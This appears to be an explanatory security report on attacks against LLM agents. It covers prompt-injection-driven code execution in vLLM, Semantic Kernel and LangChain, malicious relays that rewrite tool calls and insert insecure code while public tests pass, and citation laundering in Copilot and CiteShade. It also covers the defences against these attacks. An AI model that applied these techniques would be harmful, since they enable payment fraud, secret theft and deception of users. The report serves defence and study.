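The parser needed a converter that could only produce values, such as Python's `ast.literal_eval`, which reads numbers, strings, lists and similar values but does not call functions. The parser could also have rejected any value whose type it didn't recognise, or left it as a string. vLLM's maintainers released a fixed version on 20 August 2025, the date Wiz's *CVE-2025-9141* lists for the flaw's public disclosure.

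### Inserting an argument into a program

A related flaw, CVE-2026-26030, came to light in 2026 in Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's open-source framework for building agents, and Microsoft's own researchers described it (Microsoft, 2026). Of these cases, it most resembles SQL injection, because the software inserted a value into the text of a program and then ran the program.

The researchers built an agent that finds hotels. When a user asks for hotels in Paris, the model calls a search tool with "Paris" as the city. The tool filters its records by city, then ranks the results by how well they match the request. The framework did this filtering by inserting the city name into a line of Python and running it with `eval()`. The researchers wrote a prompt that led the model to supply code instead of a city name, and that single prompt opened the calculator program on the machine running the agent.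 The attack requires some way to influence what the agent reads, and an agent that uses the framework's in-memory store with its default search filter.

Semantic Kernel's developers had foreseen the danger, so the framework checked that the line was a single function expression and searched it for forbidden names, then ran it without access to Python's built-in functions. The researchers bypassed these safeguards because the list of forbidden names was incomplete and Python has many indirect ways to perform the same operation.

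The repair relies mainly on lists of what a filter may contain, such as comparisons and arithmetic, and rejects other constructs. This is safer because an operation the developers forgot to list stays blocked. A simpler design would compare each stored city with the argument directly, as a parameterised query does. The software would not need to search the argument for code, because it would never run the argument.

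Microsoft also describes CVE-2026-25592, a flaw in the framework's .NET version that came from exposing a function to the model by mistake, not from confusing data with commands. Semantic Kernel can run an agent's code in an isolated environment, and the function copies files from there to the host computer. A label in the source code wrongly marked it as a tool the model could call, which let the model choose where on the host to save a file. An injected prompt could therefore make the model save a program in the folder whose programs Windows runs when a user signs in.

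Here the software parsed the call correctly, and a stricter parser would not have helped. The maintainers removed the label so that the model could no longer call the function. They also added a destination check for developers whose own code calls the function.

### Storing a reply and loading it again

An agent's software often saves the model's replies, for example in a conversation history, a log or a cache. To save an object held in memory, the software writes it out as text (serialisation). It later rebuilds the object from that text, and a reply that was harmless when it arrived can become dangerous at that point.

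LangChain, a library for building agents, marks its own saved objects with a reserved key. When the loader finds a dictionary (a set of named values) containing this key, it rebuilds an object of the type named there instead of returning plain data. The metadata attached to a model's reply can include free-form dictionaries, which might also contain the key. The saving function failed to mark such dictionaries as plain data, so the loader could rebuild them as objects. A researcher at the security company Cyata found the flaw (Cyata, 2025), which is known as LangGrinch and catalogued as CVE-2025-68664.

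The problem is easier to see in symbols. Let s be the function that saves something as text and r the function that loads it again. Loading should return whatever the software saved, so r(s(d)) should equal d for any plain data d. But a plain dictionary d could imitate a genuine LangChain object o so closely that both produced the same text:

$$s(d) = s(o) \quad \text{although} \quad d \neq o$$

The loader receives the same text in both cases, so if it rebuilds the genuine object, it also turns the imitation into an object. Changing the loader alone could not fix this, so the repair had to include the saving function. That function now wraps any plain dictionary that contains the reserved key, which makes its saved text different from that of a genuine object.

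To exploit the flaw, an attacker had to influence a field that the application would save and later reload. The advisory, listed as OSV's *PYSEC-2026-373* (2026), names metadata in model replies as the most common route, because prompt injection can affect it. An application could be vulnerable even if it loaded only data it had saved itself. Cyata counted 12 affected patterns of use, including common ones such as streaming events and keeping a message history. It also cites about 98 million downloads of LangChain in a single month. Neither source measured how often a model would produce the necessary structure.

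The most direct harm was the theft of secrets. Server programs often keep passwords and access keys in environment variables, settings that the operating system passes to a program. A saved object could name one of these variables, and the loader would fill in its value.

An attacker could also make the loader create any object on an approved list, with settings the attacker chose. Most of these objects do nothing when created, but Cyata found one that immediately sends a request to an address and can include a secret in it. An attacker could therefore receive the company's access keys without seeing any of the agent's replies.

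Code could run if the application then used a rebuilt Jinja2 template, which can contain code. Cyata did not find a way to run code through the loader alone. Its researcher suspected that a more direct route existed but had not confirmed one.

LangChain's maintainers also made the loader's defaults stricter. Unless a developer changes these settings, the loader now rebuilds only objects from the core library, doesn't read secrets from environment variables and blocks Jinja2 templates. The new defaults limit the damage if another imitation gets past the saving function.

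OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2564* (2026) describes two further problems in the Python library. Some older functions still used the full approved list when they loaded data, and a separate error let some imitations avoid the wrapping. An attacker could use these problems to make the library rebuild a dictionary as a chat message, possibly one that appeared to come from the system or the model. In the company's agent, a forged system message about Harrow Print's "new" account could remain in the conversation history and affect later payments.

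An application was vulnerable to this attack only if it accepted structured data from outside and kept that structure in the records it later loaded. Converting the input to plain text first would probably have prevented it. The maintainers deprecated the older functions and advised developers to use newer ones.

OSV's *CVE-2025-68665* (2025) records that the JavaScript version of LangChain was missing the same step as in the original Python flaw. Miggo adds that the JavaScript loader looked in the environment by default for any secret the application had not supplied.

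Escaping works only if developers apply it correctly everywhere. In a more robust design, the stored data would not determine which type of object the program builds. A function that loads a message history, for instance, could build only messages, treat their contents as plain text and take each message's author from a field that only the application can write. A reserved key inside the text would then have no effect.

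### Severity and known attacks

The table shows the first fixed versions and each flaw's severity on CVSS, a standard scale from 0 to 10. The vLLM and LangChain entries come from OSV, including its *CVE-2025-68664* (2025). For Semantic Kernel, the fixed versions come from Microsoft and the scores come from CraftedSignal's *AI Agent Frameworks Vulnerable to RCE via Prompt Injection* (2026).

| Flaw | Software | Fixed in | Severity |
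|---|---|---|---:|
| CVE-2025-9141 | vLLM | 0.10.1.1 | 8.8 |
| CVE-2025-68664 | LangChain core, Python | 0.3.81 and 1.2.5 | 9.3 |
| CVE-2025-68665 | LangChain core, JavaScript | 0.3.80 and 1.1.8 | 8.6 |
| PYSEC-2026-2564 | LangChain core, Python | 0.3.85 and 1.3.3 | 8.2 |
| CVE-2026-26030 | Semantic Kernel, Python | 1.39.4 | 9.9 |
| CVE-2026-25592 | Semantic Kernel, .NET | 1.71.0 | 9.9 |

The vLLM flaw affected only versions 0.10.0 and 0.10.1 because the parser was new. It could give an attacker control of a server, yet it has a lower severity score than LangGrinch, which mainly lets attackers steal secrets. One reason is that the vLLM attacker needs an account. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-9141* rates the flaw "Important" rather than critical for the same reason.

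The severity scores are a poor guide to how often an attack would work. Those for vLLM and LangChain all rate attack complexity as low, although the attacker usually has to get a model to write particular text. The scores reflect the damage that text could do once it reaches the faulty code, but don't account for the chance that a current model would refuse to write it.

Researchers and maintainers supplied the evidence for all six flaws, and none of the sources reports an attack on a real victim. HOL's *vLLM has remote code execution vulnerability in the tool call parser* (2025) does not mark the vLLM flaw as known to be exploited. CraftedSignal notes a public demonstration for Semantic Kernel, but no entry for CVE-2026-26030 in the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws. It also lists a standard statistical model's forecast of about a 3% chance that someone will try to exploit the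 flaw within 30 days.

Geordie's *Technical Advisory* reported no attacks using LangGrinch as of the day it was disclosed in December 2025, but that finding doesn't cover the months since. The advisory now includes a short working example, which a later attacker could have used instead of working out the method alone.

Attacks may also have gone unnoticed. Microsoft warns that installing the fix doesn't reveal whether somebody used the flaw earlier, and advises companies to look back for signs such as unexpected programs started by the agent's process. Theft of secrets through LangChain would be harder to detect this way, because it could consist of a single outgoing request from a program that makes many.

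## How a relay can change a reply after the model has written it

An attacker who runs a relay between the model and the orchestrator can change the account number in a `pay_invoice` call from 40718826 to 55209134 after the model has written it correctly. The orchestrator then receives a well-formed call and pays the wrong account. An attacker who plants text in an invoice, by contrast, still needs the model to write the harmful value.

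Companies use relays to reach models from many providers with a single access key, to switch providers when one fails, and to lower costs. Some customers need a relay because a provider restricts access in their region. To start using one, a developer usually changes only the address to which the agent sends its requests.

That setting is also why encryption doesn't help. TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic, protects a connection between two endpoints. An agent that calls a provider directly has one such connection, but a relay splits the route into two. The relay decrypts the agent's request, reads it to decide where to send it, and forwards it to the provider over the second encrypted connection. The reply returns by the same route. An eavesdropper on either connection sees only encrypted data, but the relay has the whole exchange in plaintext. It doesn't need to break the encryption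 or forge a certificate, because the company chose it as the endpoint.

Relays can also form chains. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), an account of a study of relays, gives the example of a developer who buys access from a reseller on the Chinese marketplace Taobao. The reseller buys from an aggregator, which in turn uses OpenRouter, a large commercial relay. Each relay can read and change the exchange, but the developer configures only the first and can't see the rest.

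### What the agent fails to check

*Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this weakness the response-path integrity gap. The paper writes a reply as r = (x, c), where x is the text a person reads and c is the execution-bearing field, which determines what the agent does next. The agent should run c only if model S produced it, written as auth_S(c) = 1.

On a direct connection the agent can take this for granted, because nobody stands between it and the provider. It takes it for granted with a relay too. The agent computes exec(c) without evaluating auth_S(c), so a different field c′ runs just as c would have, provided it fits the schema. The attacker's goal has two parts:

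$$\text{exec}(c') \neq \text{exec}(c) \quad \text{and} \quad \text{view}(r') \approx \text{view}(r)$$

Here r′ is the altered reply and view(r) is everything the user might inspect afterwards. The altered reply has to make the agent do something different while the record still looks plausible. In the payment example, the relay also carries the agent's next request, which reports the result of the payment to the model. If the relay changed the account number back there, the model could confirm to the clerk that the money had gone to Harrow Print's usual account, although the bank statement would still show the wrong one.

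The number of exposed agents is less clear. According to the paper's abstract, roughly 88% of mainstream agents use this kind of configuration. The underlying survey started with the 60 most-used applications on OpenRouter and kept the 25 for which a custom address made sense. Of these, 23 accept a user's own key or a custom address, which is 92% (22 would have been 88%). Both percentages measure how much software allows a relay, so they give little indication of how many people use one. The sample is also likely to favour software that works with relays, because OpenRouter is itself a relay.

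### What 428 relays did

Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, looked for relays that were already misbehaving. They bought access to 28 paid relays from online shops and collected 400 free ones from public communities. They ran a coding agent through each relay in an isolated environment, executed every tool call it returned, and monitored the results. They counted a relay as injecting code only if it had rewritten a tool call to use a command or software package under an attacker's control.

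One paid relay and eight free ones did this. The researchers also let the relays see cloud access keys they were monitoring, and keys shown to 17 of the free relays were later used. Another planted key controlled less than $50 of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and one relay took the money.

These counts give only a rough idea of the risk. Even if the 28 paid relays were a random sample, one case among them would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 18%. Most of the 428 relays came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and the study did not cover relays that companies arrange privately.

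The counts could also be too low. Two of the nine relays hid their tampering. One altered nothing during the first 50 requests. The other altered calls only when the agent seemed to be running commands without asking for approval, and only in projects written in Rust or Go. Other relays may have had conditions that the tests never met. The definition of injection also covered only commands and packages, so a relay that changed only bank account numbers would not have been counted.

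An honest relay can become dangerous too. Liu and colleagues set up poorly protected relays as decoys. According to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*, the decoys received more than 40,000 unauthorised access attempts. They eventually carried 440 of other people's Codex sessions and exposed 99 credentials. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was already running tool calls without human approval. The users had probably never heard of the decoys, since someone further along the chain had added them.

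Relays that companies run themselves can also be compromised. In March 2026, attackers put malicious code into LiteLLM, a widely used open-source relay. Help Net Security reports that the code had access to every request and reply that the affected systems handled.

### Passing tests on altered code

The field study showed that some relays alter tool calls, but not how this affects a user's work. To find out, Luo and colleagues built their own attack and ran it on new-api, a popular open-source relay, with five models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

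Their main test used real bugs in Django, a Python framework for building websites, from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The agent had to fix each bug. The project's public tests checked whether the fix worked, and a hidden test checked for a particular security flaw. The relay altered the agent's edit to introduce that flaw while leaving the repair intact. If the public tests still pass and the agent reports a verified repair, the developer sees a green tick beside insecure code. Luo and colleagues call this False-Green Verification.

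The altered code failed the hidden security test in 69.0% of runs, compared with 10.5% when nobody tampered with the replies. The runs covered the 12 of 18 Django bugs for which the researchers could reliably make such an edit. The paper reports 60 runs across the five models, although 69.0% fits 40 out of 58 better than any whole number out of 60.

The 69.0% is the share of runs in which the security test failed, whether or not the public tests passed. The paper's introduction says these failures happened "with public tests still passing", but the results show that the public tests passed in only 51.7% of the same runs. False-Green Verification, which requires both, therefore occurred in between 20.7% and 51.7% of runs. Many of the public-test failures had nothing to do with the relay, since the agents passed those tests only about 60% of the time without it.

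The evidence is stronger on APPS, a collection of programming exercises, where the researchers used 100 problems per model. Solutions passed the public tests 62.4% of the time with tampering and 65.4% without. Of the tampered solutions that passed, 99.7% contained the relay's less secure behaviour. False-Green Verification therefore occurred on about 62% of all the problems, though these were exercises and not working software.

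Luo and colleagues also traced how Claude Code handled one Django bug. The relay changed a single line so that the website would display users' text without first making it safe. Claude Code applied the edit, all the unit tests passed, and the agent reported a verified fix. This happened with all five models.

Inspecting the text of the replies did not reveal the change. Luo and colleagues argue that nothing a developer routinely looks at would reveal it, but no developers took part in the experiments. The altered line was visible in the code, and a reviewer who knew Django well might have questioned it. A statistical comparison with the model's normal output also flagged 54.2% of the altered runs, at a threshold meant to flag only 5% of unaltered ones, but this kind of test produces a result only after the edit has run.

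The attack also worked outside programming. On Agent Security Bench, which tests agents in ten professional roles, the relay redirected the agent on 89.1% of tasks, while planting instructions in the user's prompt succeeded on 42.6%. Luo and colleagues caution that the two rates aren't directly comparable, because prompt injection has to persuade the model and the relay doesn't. The comparison is still useful for judging defences, because switching to a model that better resists injection doesn't protect a company against its relay.

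With GPT-5.4, the relay succeeded on 95.6% of tasks, and the model refused on 28.7%. If both figures describe the same runs, at least 24.3% of them contained both a refusal and a successful attack. The result closest to the Harrow Print payment comes from AgentDojo's banking tasks, where the relay succeeded in 81.2% of attempts against an agent using Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 15.3% for the best baseline attack.

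### What the client can check alone

A company can try to catch an altered call by examining it before running it. Liu and colleagues tested three defences that need no help from the provider. A policy gate blocks shell commands that download from unapproved addresses or install unapproved packages. Anomaly screening scores each call for suspicious features. A transparency log records each request and reply in a form that nobody can later edit. It does not block anything, but investigators can use it to work out which sessions a bad relay handled.

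The table gives the results that *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* reports from the study.

| Defence | Ordinary injections | Substituted packages | Delayed or targeted injections | False alarms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Policy gate | 100% blocked | 100% blocked | not measured | 1.0% |
| Anomaly screening | 89.0% flagged | 50.0% flagged | 50.9% flagged | 6.7% |

All of these tests used artificial examples that the researchers had generated. A simulated attacker who knew about the policy gate got past it every time. The researchers recommend the gate as a coarse filter for obviously risky commands.

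When altered calls are rare, a 6.7% false-alarm rate means that most of the alarms from anomaly screening are false. If a relay altered one call in a thousand, then out of 100,000 calls the screen would flag 89 of the 100 altered ones and nearly 6,700 unaltered ones, so only about one alarm in 76 would be real. When the researchers limited the false-alarm rate to 1%, the screen caught 43.5% of ordinary injections and almost none of the substituted packages.

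Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, tested whether the agents' own safeguards would do better. They wrote 400 malicious tool calls and had a relay insert them into the work of Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode on three programming tasks. None of the agents blocked any of the calls, even in their more cautious modes. Claude Code's planning mode is supposed to limit the agent to reading files, but the restriction is an instruction to the model. The inserted calls came from the relay, not the model, so the instruction had no effect on them.

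Some of the agents can also ask a model to review a call before running it. In these tests, the review request went through the same relay, which could tamper with that exchange too. Fu, Li and colleagues then sent the reviews to a separate model over a direct connection. The reviewers blocked between 39.1% and 64.4% of the malicious calls, depending on which model did the review and how the relay had altered the reply. Honest calls made up between 9.0% and 53.2% of all the calls they blocked.

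Fu, Li and colleagues also tested a list of approved addresses and packages, which blocked only 30.8% to 44.1% of the malicious calls. A similar gate had blocked every malicious call in Liu and colleagues' tests, but those calls were all downloads and installations. Fu, Li and colleagues included calls that edited files or introduced bugs, which a list of addresses cannot catch. Such a list would not catch a false account number either, but checking the number against the company's supplier register would.

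Filters that look for odd text did even worse on Luo and colleagues' altered code. The best one used a language model to measure how unlikely the text was, and it caught 30% of the changes on APPS and 9% on Django. This is unsurprising because insecure code can look ordinary.

A relay may instead leave traces in account records. The attack that Luo and colleagues tested, for example, roughly doubled token use on the turns it altered. *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026) describes checks that compare a relay's behaviour with public interfaces and account records. These checks can reveal discrepancies, but they cannot prove which model wrote a reply or what path the reply took.

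### Signing the part that the agent runs

An agent can verify that a call came from the model only if someone at the model's end marks it in a way the relay can't imitate. Luo and colleagues propose sign-c, a scheme that uses digital signatures. The holder of a private key signs a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the message hasn't changed since. The relay doesn't have the private key, so it can't produce a valid signature for a changed account number.

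The scheme adds two programs. A gateway sits in front of the model on the provider's side, and a shim runs beside the agent and handles its traffic. When the clerk's request goes out, the shim signs it, which lets the gateway detect any change to the request. The model then writes its reply, and the gateway reduces that reply to what Luo and colleagues call its execution contract, κ(c). This contains the tool calls in order, with the identifier, name and arguments of each, and the reason the model stopped writing. The gateway combines it with three other items:

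$$b = \langle s, t, H(\kappa(q)), H(\kappa(c)) \rangle$$

Here s identifies the session, t is the turn number and q is the request. H is a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short fingerprint that in practice changes whenever the data does. The gateway signs b and sends the signature with the reply.

The shim calculates the same four items from its own request and from the reply it received. It passes the tool call on only if the signature is valid for them. If the relay has changed 40718826 to 55209134, the fingerprint of the call no longer matches the signed one, and the shim discards the reply before any money moves. The session and turn numbers stop the relay from paying Harrow Print twice by reusing a genuine call from last month. The fingerprint of the request stops the relay from attaching a genuine reply to a different question.

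Honest relays reformat replies all the time, which would break a signature over the exact characters of the whole reply. A relay might put `amount` before `payee` or remove some spaces, which changes the characters but not the payment. The company would then have to reject legitimate replies or ignore failed signatures. The execution contract has a standard form that doesn't depend on field order or spacing, so only a change to the action itself invalidates its signature.

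A relay could also delete the signature so that the agent might accept the reply as an ordinary unsigned one. To prevent this, the scheme gives the shim the provider's public key and a rule that every reply on this route must have a signature, so the shim treats a missing signature like a false one. The shim has to get the key and the rule through a channel that the relay does not control, either directly from the provider's website or as part of the shim's signed installation file. This protection fails if the relay's operator also supplies the company's software.

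With the rule in place, the relay can still refuse to forward replies, but the company would notice that its agent had stopped working.

In the experiments, the shim rejected every altered reply. It added a median of 2.97 milliseconds per call, or 0.0167% of the time the model took to answer. The percentage is small partly because the model took almost 18 seconds. For a model that answered in one second, the same delay would be about 0.3%, which is still negligible.

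The shim also accepted all 694 honest AgentDojo replies in the test, though the true rate of wrongly rejected replies could still be up to about 0.4%. The test covered only reordered fields and changed spacing on one relay. It did not cover replies that arrive in pieces, or relays that translate one provider's format into another's. Translation is one of the main reasons to use a relay, so the scheme would need testing on relays that translate before a company could rely on it.

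The signature does not cover ordinary text. If a relay left the tool calls alone but changed a link or citation marker in the answer the clerk reads, the shim would accept the reply. Luo and colleagues left the text unsigned because signing it made the shim reject every reply that a relay had reformatted.

### Sealing the relay

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a different approach, a system called AEGIS that prevents the relay's operator from reading or altering the traffic and leaves the provider's service unchanged.

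AEGIS depends on an enclave, a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. The hardware can issue a signed statement, called an attestation, containing a fingerprint of the program running inside the enclave. Before sending anything, a small client-side program requests this statement and compares the fingerprint with that of code the client has already inspected. If they match, it opens an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave. The program there decrypts the request, forwards it unchanged to the provider, and returns the reply unchanged over the encrypted connection. The operator still chooses the provider account and charges for its use, but sees only encrypted data and some usage figures.

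An attestation identifies the program but doesn't show that it can be trusted, so somebody has to read the code. Xie and colleagues kept the trusted part to 851 lines to make this practical. As a trial, they planted ten faults in it and asked two coding agents to find them. Codex found eight and Claude Code found all ten. They treat this as a sign that the code is short enough to review, but not as proof that a review would find every fault.

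| | Signed replies (sign-c) | Attested relay (AEGIS) |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to adopt it, besides the client | The model provider | The relay's operator |
| When the client checks | After the reply arrives | Before it sends the request |
| What the operator can read | Everything, unless the optional encryption is on | Sizes, timing and account details |
| What the client has to trust | The provider's key and how it was delivered | The hardware and the inspected code |
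| Median time added | 2.97 ms | 5.7 ms for a small request |

The times come from different machines and measure different things. An ordinary relay running the same forwarding code took 3.7 milliseconds, so the enclave added about 2.0 of the 5.7 milliseconds.

AEGIS protects secrets better than signed replies do. A signature on a reply does not stop a relay from copying an access key out of a request, as the 17 relays in the field study appear to have done. Luo and colleagues' scheme can also encrypt the body of the message, but that again needs a gateway on the provider's side. AEGIS also protects each piece of a reply as it arrives. With signed replies, an agent that acts before the reply is complete could run a false call before the signature arrives, unless the shim holds the call back.

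However, AEGIS works only if the relay's operator, whom the client distrusts, installs it. An honest operator could do so to prove its honesty, and a company could refuse to use relays without it, but a fraudulent operator would not install it. Enclaves have also had security flaws, and Xie and colleagues exclude physical attacks and leaks through the hardware from their guarantees. The sizes and timing of encrypted messages also reveal information about the text, and other researchers have reconstructed text from the lengths of the tokens in a streamed reply.

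Both designs assume that the relay should pass the request on unchanged, but some relays choose a model for the customer and rewrite the request to suit it. *VeriRouter* (2026) proposes a way for a client to verify that a particular model produced the reply from some approved version of the request, without learning what the relay added. This does not guarantee that the reply is safe or accurate.

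### Whether any provider signs its replies

Liu and colleagues reported in April 2026 that, to their knowledge, no major provider signed tool calls in a form the client could check. The MCP specification had no such mechanism either.

The closest thing to a signed tool call is a feature of Anthropic's service. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of technical controls on running models, lists it under that heading. Anthropic signs the blocks of reasoning that Claude produces before it answers. When the agent sends a block back in a later request, Anthropic's service can check that Claude wrote it. This protects Anthropic from forged reasoning, but it doesn't let the clerk's company check the account number in a call to `pay_invoice`, because the signature covers only the reasoning and Anthropic does the checking.

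*Beyond Training* also notes that OpenAI's strict schemas check structure without signing anything, and that Amazon's Bedrock service keeps audit logs but doesn't sign individual calls. As the survey describes them, none of these services does what sign-c requires. In their tests, Luo and colleagues ran a gateway that stood in for the provider. For now, a company worried about its relay can connect directly to the provider, which removes the problem but gives up the relay's benefits.

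### A false number with a valid signature

Suppose providers did sign their replies, and Harrow Print's fraudster worked through the invoice instead of the relay. The invoice shows the fraudster's account number, 55209134. The shim signs a request containing that number, and the gateway confirms that nobody has changed the request. The model copies the number into `account_number`, the gateway signs the call, and the shim verifies the signature. The company pays the fraudster even though every signature is valid.

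The result is the same if indirect prompt injection or a poisoned tool description caused the model to write the number. AEGIS would also deliver the false number unchanged, and Xie and colleagues explicitly exclude from their scope a model that produces a malicious call by itself.

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same limit in a scheme that signs calls between an agent and its tools. A call that the agent makes under the influence of planted text goes through the same software as any other and gets a valid signature. The scheme therefore adds a table of permitted tools and arguments, fixed before the agent reads any outside material. The table can stop the agent from using a tool that the task doesn't need, but if planted text leads the agent to call a permitted tool with permitted arguments, the call passes both checks. In the invoice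 example, the protection would depend on whether the table allowed any eight-digit account number or only Harrow Print's.

A signature can show that the model wrote 55209134, but not where the model got the number. It would still help after a fraud, because if the signed call contained the false number, the company's investigators could rule out the relay and start with the invoice.

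## How false claims get credited to trusted sources

A citation seems to show the clerk where the model got an account number, which a signature cannot do. Suppose the clerk asks for Harrow Print's bank details before paying the invoice, and the agent replies with 55209134 and cites the supplier's signed contract. The citation gives the clerk a reason not to check the number, so a fraudster who can influence the answer would also want to choose the cited source.

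MITRE's entry on citations lists three variants of this attack. In the first, the answer cites the wrong source. The agent might take the number from the fraudster's email but cite the contract, which contains a different number. In the second, the answer cites an invented source, such as a notice of new bank details that nobody sent. In the third, the citation is correct but an adversary supplied the content, as when a fraudster saves a forged notice in a folder that the agent searches.

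Citation laundering makes a model credit a false claim to a trusted source that does not support it. A reader who opens the source would discover the problem, and a reader who looks for an invented source would find that it doesn't exist. But if the source is a forgery that contains the false claim, opening it would only make the claim more convincing.

### False bank details in Microsoft 365 Copilot

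*Living off Microsoft Copilot* (Bargury, 2024) demonstrated this kind of fraud on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's files, emails and messages. Bargury, a co-founder of the security company Zenity, presented the attack at the Black Hat conference that August.

The attack begins with an email from outside the company that gives false bank details for a supplier, worded as an answer to a question an employee is likely to ask. When an employee asks that question, Copilot's search finds the email and adds its text to the model's prompt. According to Bargury, Copilot did not distinguish external messages from internal ones.

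Copilot would normally have cited the attacker's email as its source, which would have exposed the fraud, so Bargury had to control the reference too. He found that the model writes only a numbered marker, which the program on the user's screen turns into a reference using data the model never receives. The email was part of the prompt, so Bargury could use it to tell the model which marker to write. Zenity Labs' *Techniques from Zenity's GenAI Attacks Matrix Incorporated into MITRE ATLAS* reports that Copilot gave the attacker's bank details and cited a reputable file.

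MITRE added the attack to ATLAS as a case study. Zenity Labs describes a scenario in which the victim transfers the money, but no theft took place. Lazzaro (2024), in *Microsoft’s AI Copilot can be weaponized as an ‘automated phishing machine’*, reports that Bargury's attacks were proofs of concept, not evidence that criminals were using them. *ConfusedPilot* (2024) examined a related weakness, in which planted text corrupts Copilot's answers and the errors spread through a company, affecting its sales or manufacturing.

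What Microsoft changed afterwards is less clear. Lazzaro cites its head of AI incident detection and response as saying that the company was working with Bargury on the vulnerabilities, but none of these accounts describes a specific repair to references. Attackers could still use email for some time, since EchoLeak, which researchers disclosed in June 2025, also began with an email. By mid-2026, Copilot's references could open the relevant passage of a long file instead of the whole file, which may help readers who check them.

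### The three stages of a citation

Copilot uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds documents relevant to a question and gives them to the model with the question. *CiteShade* (Guo, 2026) divides citation in such a system into retrieval, generation and verification.

Retrieval determines which documents the model can cite. Zenity Labs' *A Look Inside Microsoft Copilot’s RAG System* reports that Copilot's software adds each document to the prompt with its title, type and date before the contents. The model might mistake an email that imitates this layout for a separate file. Choi and colleagues used this kind of disguise in their data attacks. Zenity Labs worked out the layout by getting Copilot to print parts of its prompt, but the output varied between attempts, so the details are uncertain.

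In the most common design, the model writes citation markers into the text as it generates the answer. Some systems return the text and the source identifiers in separate fields, and others add the citations after the answer is complete. None of these designs requires a marker to identify the document that the claim came from.

In the verification stage, a model usually judges whether the cited document supports the claim. Some systems also repair citations by substituting the most similar document they retrieved. Guo points out that this can give a false answer a better-looking source without correcting the answer. If a system has no verification stage, readers have to check the citations themselves.

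Citations are often wrong even without an adversary. Guo puts their correctness at roughly 10% to 40% for long answers on open-domain benchmarks, citing work from 2023 and 2025. This is partly because one sentence may combine several documents with something the model learned in training, in which case no single document is the right one to cite. An attacker can exploit readers who are used to loose citations.

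### What a pointer guarantees

A model can cite a source by writing out the full reference, with a title and web address, or by writing a pointer that software resolves. When it writes the full reference, it can invent a source, because it can write a plausible fake title as easily as a real one.

Microsoft Copilot cites sources with numbered markers that point to items in its context. Zenity Labs' *Phantom References in Microsoft Copilot* tested how far a user could manipulate these markers. When the researchers asked for particular markers, Copilot displayed sources that it had retrieved but not cited on its own. This worked for files, emails and websites, but only for those already in Copilot's context, so a user could make it cite a wrong source but not an invented one.

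As with the marker `[S2]` in the earlier example, the lookup does not check the claim. A resolved pointer guarantees only that the reader sees a retrieved document, with a title and link from the software's records instead of the model's text. Those records may still be misleading, because someone who can add a file to a shared folder can usually choose its title.

In a stricter design, the model points to a passage, and the software copies it from the stored document and displays it beside the claim. This guarantees that the quotation is genuine. If the agent gave 55209134 but pointed to the contract's payment clause, the clerk would see a different number in the quotation. The clerk would still have to compare the two numbers, and they would match if the agent had quoted a forged notice containing the false number.

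An incorrect reference in Copilot can mislead people and also give software the wrong information. Each reference carries the sensitivity label of the document it names, and a company's security software may log that label or act on it.

### CiteShade

Bargury's email contained an instruction for Copilot to write a specific marker. Guo's attack, CiteShade, can produce the same kind of false reference without giving the model any instruction.

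The attacker chooses a question, a false answer and a trusted document to credit for it. The trusted document is relevant to the question but does not support the false answer. The attacker controls one other document and cannot change the question, the prompt, the model or the remaining documents, at least one of which supports the correct answer. In the Harrow Print case, the model's input would still include the contract with the right account number.

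The attack succeeds only if the search finds the attacker's document and the model both gives the false answer and attaches the trusted document's marker to it. The main tests skipped the search and put the attacker's document straight into the prompt.

To get the false answer, Guo had another language model write a short encyclopedia-style text that stated it as fact, with invented details. Guo tried versions on one of the models until one worked, which took an average of 3.2 queries per question. To get the marker, Guo added a sentence claiming that the trusted document confirms the answer, with that document's label at the end. This sentence contains no command, but it makes the model likely to add the label when it repeats the claim. Guo calls this combination the hybrid attack.

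Guo tested it on six small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The 200 questions, drawn from the MultiModalQA and HotpotQA datasets, typically require combining facts from more than one source. Each question came with three sources, and the attacker's text replaced one of them. The table gives the results for MultiModalQA. The last column shows the results of a simpler attack that directly tells the model what to answer and which source to cite.

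| Model | Cites the trusted source with no attack | Gives the false answer, hybrid attack | Laundered citation, hybrid attack | Laundered citation, direct instruction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 25% | 68% | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 1% | 48% | 0% | 1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 65% | 91% | 30% | 32% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60% | 80% | 9% | 47% |
| Phi-4-mini | 41% | 88% | 27% | 41% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 36% | 85% | 64% | 84% |

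The two most prominent numbers in the paper come from different models. False answers rose from 1% to 68% with Qwen2.5-VL-3B, but laundering succeeded only 13% of the time on that model. The highest laundering rate, 84%, was for Gemma-4-E4B with a direct instruction, and the rate without one was 64%. For most of the models, getting a false answer was much easier than getting one with the chosen citation.

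The hybrid attack often didn't change how frequently the model cited the trusted source. On MultiModalQA, only Gemma cited it more under attack (69%, up from 36%). Qwen2.5-VL-3B cited it 25% of the time with or without the attack, and Qwen3-4B cited it less under attack. A model that regularly cites a trusted source may keep doing so after an attacker has changed its answer.

Those citation habits depend partly on where a source appears. Without an attack, Qwen2.5-VL-3B cited the first source in 6% of answers, the second in 25% and the third in 20%. When Guo swapped the labels, the citations tended to follow the label more than the document. Moving the trusted source from first to second place raised the laundering rate for the direct instruction from 3% to 13%, with no change to the attacker's text.

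This also makes the attack harder to carry out than the table suggests. Guo assumes the attacker can't reorder the sources, but the reported results depend on the trusted source being second. Guo suggests that an attacker could influence the order through details such as titles or dates. The attacker's sentence also has to contain the trusted document's label, which a real system might not assign until someone asks the question. Getting the attacker's document retrieved may be less of an obstacle. In a separate test, a standard search ranked the generated texts among the top three results for 95% of questions, though the collection held only about 500 documents.

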